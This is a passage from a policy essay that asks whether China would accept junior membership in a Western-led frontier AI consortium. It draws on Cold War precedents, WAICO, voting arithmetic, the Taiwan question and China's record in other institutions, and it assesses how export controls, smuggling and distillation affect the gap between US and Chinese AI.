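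According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union argued that fair negotiations were impossible while the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to coerce others. The Soviets also asked what guaranteed that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs, and the Americans replied only that they would do so once the safeguards protected everyone. The Soviets would accept periodic inspections of declared sites but not inspectors stationed permanently on their territory.

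The Soviet plan had the same weakness with the sides swapped. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on a system of control, and Wu reports that the Soviet side recognised that nobody could guarantee a later agreement.

The Soviet Union showed some signs of flexibility. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In 1947 the Soviet Union also suggested that the authority could take some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to find out which decisions the Soviets meant.

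At the end of 1946, 10 of the commission's 12 members backed a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued without success until November 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

A firmer American promise probably wouldn't have changed the result, because Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his bombs either. Doubts about the American promise gave the Soviet Union a reason to race, but it had other strong reasons.

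The American nuclear lead was also smaller than the one a consortium hopes for. It lasted only four years, and Wu argues that the bomb was too destructive to help much in shaping the post-war balance of power. A country facing an intelligence explosion might have less hope of catching up than the Soviet Union did, but also more to fear from being excluded.

The argument over who should move first applies more directly to AI. China would have to open its data centres and chip factories while the founders continued to train frontier models, much as the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. China could reasonably ask the founders to fix a date for giving up some of their control.

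### The Soviet approach to NATO

On 31 March 1954 the Soviet Union told the United States, Britain and France that it was willing to discuss joining NATO, the military alliance they had formed with other Western countries in 1949. The three governments rejected the proposal on 7 May.

In *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954* (Molotov, 1954), the Soviet foreign minister explained the idea to other Soviet leaders five days before they sent the note. He wanted to stop the European Defence Community, a planned Western European army that would include West German troops. The Soviet Union had already proposed a security treaty for all of Europe, but critics said its real aim was to push the Americans out and destroy NATO. Molotov thought that offering to join NATO would help answer them.

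Molotov expected a refusal, which he thought would expose NATO as a bloc directed against other countries. To protect Soviet prestige, he advised offering only to examine the question of membership, without applying.

He had also considered what to do if the answer was yes. Soviet membership would "radically change the character of the pact", and he would count that as a great success. Moscow would ask all members to promise not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and would raise the issues of American bases in Europe and cuts in armed forces.

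The day after the Soviet note arrived, a British minister told the House of Lords that much of it criticised Western plans for European defence, and promised to consult the United States and France (Hansard, 1954). The three governments then replied that Soviet membership would be incompatible with NATO's aims. The French Government (1954) also called on the Soviet Union to remove the causes of Europe's division, in particular by allowing a settlement of the German and Austrian questions.

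VoxUkraine's *The U.S. showed its hostile position by rejecting the USSR's NATO membership* quotes further reasons from NATO's secretary general, Lord Ismay. Members had to support personal freedom and democracy. Each also had to show the other 13 its military, economic and industrial position and let them check it thoroughly. Ismay asked whether the Soviet Union was ready to do that.

The French parliament rejected the European Defence Community that August, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Warsaw Pact. West German rearmament was probably a stronger reason for the pact than the refusal a year earlier, but Moscow remembered the refusal. Fox News' *Putin Cites 1954 NATO Application* describes how Vladimir Putin read from the Soviet note 47 years later, with President Bush beside him, when a reporter asked about NATO's expansion.

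The Western governments didn't break a promise in 1954. NATO's members could invite other European countries only by unanimous agreement, and they had never offered the Soviet Union a place. But the case shows how hard it can be to judge a rival's application. Molotov was using the offer as propaganda, but he had also thought about how to use it if the West accepted.

A consortium could test China's intentions by asking for a major concession, such as permanent inspectors in its chip factories, and saying in advance what China would get in return. The Western governments made no such offer to the Soviet Union. In May 1955 the Soviet Union signed a treaty restoring Austria's independence, which met one of the French demands but brought it no closer to joining NATO.

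Ismay's objections would apply to China almost unchanged. Forethought's entry rules don't require a country to be democratic, but members could still vote against China because it isn't a democracy, or because they think it would change the organisation from within.

These two refusals can't show how likely a consortium would be to admit China, because both came from the early Cold War and involved much the same governments. Founders sometimes admit a rival. The World Trade Organization's members admitted China in 2001, but they were giving it better access to their markets, not a share in a technology that might decide which country is strongest.

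## Would China accept junior membership?

Even if China believed the founders' promise, it might not want what they promised. Nobody has offered China a place in a consortium, so any answer is partly a guess. But China has said a good deal about American-led AI groups, has founded an AI organisation, and has decades of experience in bodies that other countries set up.

### The organisation China founded

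On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

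SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and none is among Forethought's nine proposed founders. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, notes that India did not sign either, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, did. He is surprised that only ten African countries signed on the first day, given how much China has lent and built there.

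The agreement establishing WAICO takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and 北京日报 published the decision as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify, which meant two more ratifications were needed.

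Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through WAICO's charter article by article. The organization's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI. Its tasks include matching members that need AI with members that supply it, coordinating technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of these tasks involves training a frontier model or limiting anyone else's training, so WAICO is not a rival consortium.

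Any state may apply, and the charter sets no entry criteria. A Council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 must attend, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. China could not decide anything alone even if only three countries ratified, a case in which Magliveras worries that a single vote might be enough. Two members would have to attend, and two thirds of two rounds up to two.

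China therefore founded an organisation in which it has one vote in 38 and no veto. This carries little risk for China, because it is the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members, and the Council can't order it to do anything it would seriously object to. It also provides most of the aid. Caixin Global reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries.

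Outside experts disagree about how much WAICO matters. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly a container for projects China was already running with individual countries. She expects it to give China more partners, steady support at the United Nations and new customers for its models. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, thinks it could slowly make China's approach to AI governance seem normal, even if it never replaces existing bodies. *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a broader shift by China from exporting infrastructure and technical standards to remaking the rules and institutions of AI governance.

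This would give China a large group of countries to work with if it declined junior membership, though it would not help China train a better model than the consortium.

### What Beijing says about American-led groups

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity. It said governments should not draw ideological lines in the field or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports this response and goes further, saying China would not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others".

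Admitting China to the consortium could partly answer the ministry's complaint. It would not address the newspaper's, because as a junior member China would hand control of its most advanced AI to an organisation that others run.

Beijing was just as unreceptive in September, when Dario Amodei argued for a global slowdown and for American curbs on China's AI, a clash reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

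He was more forthcoming the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that governments needed to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI from getting out of control, that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. China has a veto in the UN Security Council and can usually count on many votes in the General Assembly, so it would lose influence if the subject moved to a consortium.

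Chinese researchers have published similar views. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a comparison in which the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute accuses the United States of trying to lock in its technological dominance through export controls and small, exclusive rule-making groups. The institute contrasts this with China's support for equal sovereignty and freely available models.

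It still lists six areas where the two countries could work together, including joint governance of extremely dangerous AI, such as models that could help make bioweapons, and research on climate and public health. Joint development of frontier AI is not among them. One institute can't speak for Chinese scholars in general, and this one stays close to the government's position.

Governments often denounce a group before they join it, so statements like these are weak evidence that China would refuse. China called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory for years before joining it. The numbers in an actual offer would probably matter more to Beijing than either side's slogans.

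### What the Forethought terms would give Beijing

China could afford the 23% of the equity that Forethought's plan would sell to later members. If the project cost $1 trillion and members paid in proportion to their holdings, that stake would cost $230 billion, a little over 1% of China's annual output. The stake would also give China a seat on the board, where its representative would hear about the project's plans.

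Voting power is harder to get, because blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes. The table assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, which favors China, and that governments hold all the equity. The WAICO figure is based on rounded population numbers, which put its 37 known members at about 40% of the world's people.

| Who votes against the founders | Their share of the votes | Extra percentage points needed to block |
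|---|---|---|
| China, with only its part of the reserve | 0.9% | 32.5 |
| China, after buying the whole 23% | 23.9% | 9.5 |
| China and the 36 other known WAICO members | 26% | 7.4 |
| China and every country with a share of the reserve | 33% | Just over 0.3 |

Even in the last row, with every other government in the reserve on its side, China would fall just short and would need one founder to side with it. New Zealand's holding might be too small, but any other founder's would probably be enough. In practice, China could not buy all 23%, because other governments and companies would want some of it. Many countries in the reserve are also friends of the United States.

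If the reserve carries no votes, China's position is worse. Its 23 points would be about 26% of the remaining 90, and it would need more than seven points from the founders. The six-of-nine rule counts only founders, so China would have no say in it.

Without a blocking vote, China could not stop the founders from choosing the AI's values. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a board led by Washington is unlikely to train a model to uphold them.

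Under the draft treaty, members also promise not to use AI to persecute people on their own soil. As a member, China would have to accept the other members' judgement of how its police use AI in Xinjiang, where it has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, and the founders could punish it without any votes from outside their group.

### Taiwan

Forethought's plan would invite Taiwan to join only later, under the name "Chinese Taipei". China has accepted similar arrangements before. In 1991 China joined APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, together with Chinese Taipei and Hong Kong. A year later the members of GATT agreed that China should enter before Taiwan. Ministers approved the two applications a day apart in November 2001, and Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization three weeks after China.

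APEC and the WTO deal with trade, and China has been less willing to accept Taiwan's participation in other bodies. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 but has not been invited since, because China objects to the party that now governs the island. A project that might produce a decisive military advantage would be more sensitive than either trade or health.

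The name is easier to settle than the obligations. If Taiwan joined, it would be unclear whether a Chinese blockade of the island counted as an attack on a member or as an internal Chinese matter. Beijing would also want the members' promise to respect sovereignty to cover its claim to Taiwan, but Washington sells weapons to Taiwan and would be very unlikely to agree. The founders could leave both questions vague, as diplomats have done with Taiwan for decades, but that would be dangerous in a crisis.

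Taiwan would also object. It makes most of the founders' chips, yet they would be asking it to accept a lower rank than New Zealand to please China, which threatens it.

### China's record in other countries' organisations

| Body | What China did | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Took over Taiwan's seat in 1980 | About 6% of the votes today; no veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined in 1992 | One of five recognised nuclear powers |
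| World Trade Organization | Applied to GATT in 1986 and entered in 2001 | Formally equal, with extra obligations |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Joined the talks in 2003 and signed in 2006 | The same share as the United States |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Proposed it in 2013 and opened it in 2016 | Over a quarter of the votes; a veto on major decisions |
| Nuclear arms talks with the US and Russia | Refused to take part in 2020 | By far the smallest arsenal of the three |

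China's entry into the WTO is the best evidence that it will accept hard terms. China negotiated for 15 years to join a system that others had designed, and then took on duties that most members don't have. For 15 years after entry, importing countries could disregard Chinese prices when calculating anti-dumping tariffs, which usually made the tariffs higher. For 12 years they could use a special rule to limit surges of Chinese imports. Other members reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years.

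China put up with this because it badly wanted secure access to foreign markets. The US Congress had been voting every year on whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods, and WTO entry ended that. No other organisation could offer as much. Zhu Rongji, then prime minister, also used the negotiations to push through economic reforms that state companies and local officials opposed.

A junior member of the consortium would have to give up independent frontier training, and the founders' votes would settle any dispute. Joining the WTO, by contrast, did not require China to stop making anything. China could also sue other members before neutral judges, and it won some of its cases.

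Chinese officials may also remember what happened after China joined the WTO. They believed that the special treatment of Chinese prices had to end in December 2016, but the United States and the European Union interpreted the terms differently and kept using similar methods. China brought a case against the EU but suspended it in 2019. That December the WTO's appeals court stopped working because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges. This experience would give a Chinese negotiator reasons to doubt that junior status would be temporary and that the treaty would protect China in the meantime.

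ITER, a joint scientific project to build a shared fusion machine, is the closest case in form. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the EU has about 45% of the votes and each other member has about 10%, and that many decisions must be unanimous. China is therefore junior to the EU but level with the United States, Japan and Russia, and can often block a decision. China has also kept building its own fusion machines. A fusion reactor is unlikely to let whoever finishes first dominate everyone else, so ITER's members have less to fear from each other than members of an AI consortium would.

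China has tried being a junior partner in a sensitive technology at least once. In 2003 it pledged €200 million to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The Europeans excluded it from important decisions and from the encrypted service for governments. China put its efforts into its own system, BeiDou, which reached worldwide coverage in 2020.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank came out of a different frustration, with China's position in the IMF. In 2010 IMF members agreed to raise China's share of the fund's capital from 4% to about 6%, still far below China's share of the world economy. The US Congress took five years to approve the change. Meanwhile Xi proposed a new development bank, and Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined it over American objections.

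China holds just over a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it can block major decisions, which need three quarters. If Forethought's proposal had also required three quarters, the 26% that China and its WAICO partners might hold would be enough for a veto. China could well ask for that threshold, since it chose the same one for the bank.

In cases like these, Hárs finds that China tends to work inside an existing organisation if it can gain enough influence there, because an old institution has more prestige than a new one. If Western countries refuse to give up their leading positions, China tends to create a parallel institution. It usually stays in the old one too, as it has in the IMF, where it has no veto. It can tolerate a minor role there partly because the IMF has no power over a country that doesn't need to borrow.

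China has behaved quite differently where military power is at stake. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the same legal status as the United States, and two months later it conducted one of its largest nuclear tests. In 2020 the United States invited China to join it and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons. China then had roughly 320 warheads, against 5,800 for the United States and about 6,400 for Russia. Fu Cong, the Chinese diplomat responsible for arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it wouldn't.

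China has accepted a lower rank in finance, trade and science when it could continue its own programmes, but it has refused limits that might lock it into a weaker military position. A consortium on Forethought's terms would give China a minority vote, end its independent frontier training and possibly give other countries a decisive advantage. Nothing in this record suggests that China would accept all three together.

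### Negotiating with Washington as an equal

China can also influence American AI policy by talking to the American president. After Trump and Xi held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*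 (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These results are limited. Neither government has accepted inspections or a limit on training, and each can describe the outcome as it likes. From Beijing's point of view, though, the format is much better than the consortium's. With only two parties, neither can outvote the other, and China gives up nothing until it agrees to.

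If Washington uses the dialogue to settle the most important questions directly with Beijing, the eight smaller founders will learn the outcome afterwards, and China will have even less reason to join an organisation in which it ranks below the United States. But regular talks could also give both sides practice with small commitments. If both governments actually used an incident channel, each would learn something about whether the other reports bad news honestly.

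### Why China might accept

The strongest argument that China would accept assumes a large and obvious gap in capability. If Chinese leaders learned that the consortium's AI had begun to improve itself and that their own laboratories were several years behind, they could no longer expect to stay level by refusing. They would depend on the founders' goodwill, with no seat, no votes and no right to buy chips. Even a humiliating offer can be better than that, by Gruber's reasoning.

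The economic gain could also be large. If China bought the whole 23% and the project earned $10 trillion a year, China would receive an annual dividend of $2.3 trillion, more than a tenth of its current GDP. That is about 26 times what it would receive as a country in good standing.

Shares might be especially attractive to China because its AI companies struggle to make money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese laboratories have undercut their American rivals by giving away their model weights, which has also made it very hard to charge for their own models. Fierce competition inside China keeps reducing their profits. She thinks some may lack the money to keep competing. A government tired of supporting them might see some appeal in owning a quarter of a profitable monopoly.

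Fear of losing control over AI might also bring China in. Guo's remarks in September show that official statements can discuss the subject, and leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. If the Communist Party thought that a rushed project anywhere could end its rule, it would want to see inside the most advanced one. A board seat and a say over safety rules would then be valuable even without a veto.

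This last argument supports a halt at least as well as it supports membership. Under a halt, China would get the safety without accepting a lower rank than the United States. Fear of AI would give Chinese leaders a reason to prefer the consortium only if they believed the founders would go ahead regardless.

### Why it would probably refuse

China would accept junior membership only if the democracies had a wide lead in AI, which they don't have today. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of AI performance, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can download it, and it is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. If China joined as a junior member, it would be giving up a working industry for a minority stake in someone else's.

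Sovereignty is a harder problem than money. The Communist Party has spent years trying to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology, and the consortium would ask it to depend on foreigners for the most important technology. China would also have to open its data centres and chip factories to inspectors from countries that the Party suspects of wanting to overthrow it.

Status matters too. A Chinese leader who signed would have to explain at home why the world's second-largest economy had less say than a group that included countries as small as New Zealand. Party propaganda often recalls the treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century, and critics could easily compare the agreement to them.

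Distrust makes each of these problems worse. Even if China were willing to accept a junior role for ten years, it would face the same commitment problem the Soviet Union faced over the Baruch Plan.

On present evidence, China is much more likely to refuse junior membership than accept it, though it might not refuse openly. It could say it welcomes the idea, ask for talks under the United Nations and demand founding status, while its laboratories carried on as before. China would give up almost nothing by doing this, and the founders would have to decide whether to improve the terms or go ahead without it.

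### Evidence that would change the odds

Requests for specific terms would be the clearest sign of Chinese interest. If Chinese negotiators privately asked for a three-quarters threshold, a share of the encryption key or a rule about Taiwan, they would be treating membership as negotiable. General speeches about fairness would be much less informative. So would the number of countries in WAICO, since joining it requires so little of them.

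Inspections would be another good test, because they are hard to fake. China could let foreign experts into one large data centre as part of the dialogue with Washington, perhaps in return for a visit to an American one. If it refused a single visit on equal terms, it would hardly accept permanent inspectors as a junior member.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models needs watching over several years. China would be more likely to accept junior membership if the gap grew steadily and Chinese officials admitted this in their own planning documents. It would be less likely to accept if it made a breakthrough in chipmaking, or if WAICO's members moved to pool their computing power and train a frontier model together.

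The founders could also test why China objects by offering better terms, such as founding status or a veto limited to a few matters like the AI's values and the use of force. If Beijing refused these as firmly as it refused junior membership, its objection would be to joining any American-led project. If it began to bargain, the main obstacle would be its rank, and the United States would have to decide how much of its 52% it was willing to give up.

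## Does denying technology make an excluded state race harder?

If China stays outside the consortium, it will probably keep building its own AI with whatever chips it can make, rent or smuggle. Withholding technology slows a rival by taking away things it needs, but also speeds it up by giving it a reason to try harder. Arguments about whether to withhold more from China often conflate these effects. China can be spending far more on chips because of export controls and still be further behind than it would have been without them.

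### Fewer inputs, more effort

Suppose a rival is 24 months from some goal in AI, and denial cuts its speed by 30%. It now needs 24 ÷ 0.7, or about 34 months. If it responds by working harder and raises its reduced speed by 20%, it moves at 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of its original speed and needs about 29 months, still five more than without denial. Denial would backfire only if the extra effort raised the reduced speed by more than 43%, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43.

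| Cut in speed | Months needed with no extra effort | Rise in the reduced speed that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 11% |
| 30% | 34 | 43% |
| 50% | 48 | 100% |
| 70% | 80 | 233% |

A weak embargo is the most likely to backfire, because it may alarm the rival almost as much as a strict one while denying it much less technology.

The effect also depends on timing, because an embargo can slow a rival within months but a new chip industry takes years to build. Suppose the 30% cut lasts three years, after which new domestic factories lift the rival to 10% above its original speed. A goal that was originally 24 months away now takes 34 months, while one that was 12 years away still takes 12 years. The rival reaches anything more distant sooner than it would have without the embargo. Founders who expect AGI in three years can therefore worry much less about spurring China to build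 its own chip industry than founders who expect it in fifteen.

### Self-reliance came first

China would clearly have subsidised chips without American restrictions, though perhaps not as heavily. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, and announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE by cutting off its American parts in April 2018, blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and did not restrict AI chips until October 2022.

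The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) puts the total at nearly $100 billion. The second round was 47% bigger than the first and the third was 69% bigger than the second, which fits a modest increase in effort after 2022. But the second round came after the shocks to ZTE and Huawei, so nobody knows how fast the fund would have grown without those shocks.

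More money may not have sped up development much anyway. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What the controls did to Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The company's best chip still does only about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's current chip is, by its specifications, about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 960, will go on sale that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

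Even Huawei's present output depends partly on foreign components. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the memory controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of it this year. Epoch estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain stockpiled or smuggled memory, half use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and only 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

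Chinese memory makers have responded by expanding production. At the end of 2025 the largest, CXMT, used 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory. Analysts expect it to use 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. The controls surely account for some of this, since Chinese chip designers can no longer buy from Samsung. But a worldwide memory shortage would have encouraged CXMT to expand anyway.

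The delay is clearest in lithography. Western governments began restricting chipmaking equipment for China in 2019. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has had to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Without the restrictions, SMIC would almost certainly have bought ASML's best machines, as TSMC did, and China would have had less reason to develop its own. China is putting more effort into its own machines as a result, but that effort is unlikely to pay off this decade.

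Huawei would probably be a much stronger competitor to Nvidia today if it had kept its access to TSMC. In 2019, before the AI chip controls, Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip, which TSMC made. The United States cut off that arrangement in 2020.

In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s a year by 2030. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

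### How much of the compute gap would exist anyway?

The United States has gained about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and the gap between individual sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI.

The controls can't explain the whole gap. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Companies with so little income would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market. But the figures leave out much state spending, and investors may have stayed away partly because Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips.

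Chinese demand for AI chips certainly exceeded supply. Between 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. Those imports were equivalent to only 220,000 H100s.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025. Epoch combined two methods to get this figure. The first started from indictments and press reports, which covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted from legitimate supply chains, and then allowed for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

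The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If the highest figure is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI compute. Customs records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly. The controls still slow development, though by less, because smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price and come without the maker's support. Without the controls, the same companies could have openly bought more chips for the same money.

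Epoch's estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American rules generally allow this, with some conditions, so China's laboratories have more compute than the amount inside China suggests. Park notes that the US government issued guidance in May 2026 on when chip exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China need a licence. But rented compute gives the Chinese government little security, because the owner or its government can cut it off.

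### How far behind are the models?

If the controls have slowed China, its best models should be further behind than they would be without them. Several groups have measured the current gap. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, uses some tests that developers cannot see in advance. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares hacking skill. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks.

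| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking skill of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from six months earlier.

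The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and put it at 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 2.7% lead at a score of about 1,500 means voters prefer the leading model roughly 56% of the time. Voters may not notice a difference that matters a lot in a long research task. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of around 3% in October as the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower in the spring.

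The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming. But government testers found it well behind those models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

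scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that even on a single test, the gap between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in June, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has overtaken, and four months if measured from the June model, which it still trails. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of six and a half months.

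A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in performance. CAISI's ratings imply that on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about the same time, would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI compared only public models, so its ratings leave out any stronger unreleased ones.

A roughly steady gap means that Chinese models have been improving about as fast as American ones, with far less compute. This does not necessarily mean the controls have failed, because following is easier than leading. Egan notes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a follower can reach last year's frontier with much less compute than the leader needed. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 fitted this trend, so its efficiency is weak evidence that scarcity made Chinese engineers unusually inventive.

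Chinese laboratories may also be learning from American models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the accusations are right, the gap between American and Chinese models partly reflects how quickly Chinese companies can copy, and chip controls do little to prevent copying. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on them.

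### Did scarcity make Chinese models open?

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the chip ban pushed Chinese laboratories to share their models and build on each other's work, because this saved compute. Publishing the weights also lets customers run a model on their own chips, which helps a developer that is short of chips. The House committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier. Its report treats the models' spread as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

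Chinese companies might have published their weights even without the ban. The American company Meta had popularized the practice in 2023, and newcomers often give products away to win users. A laboratory that publishes its weights also has not necessarily caught up. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

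### A brake or a protected market?

McGuire makes the strongest case that the controls are the main thing slowing Chinese AI. He assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, well above most estimates. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia would grow faster. DeepSeek's experience supports his case. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

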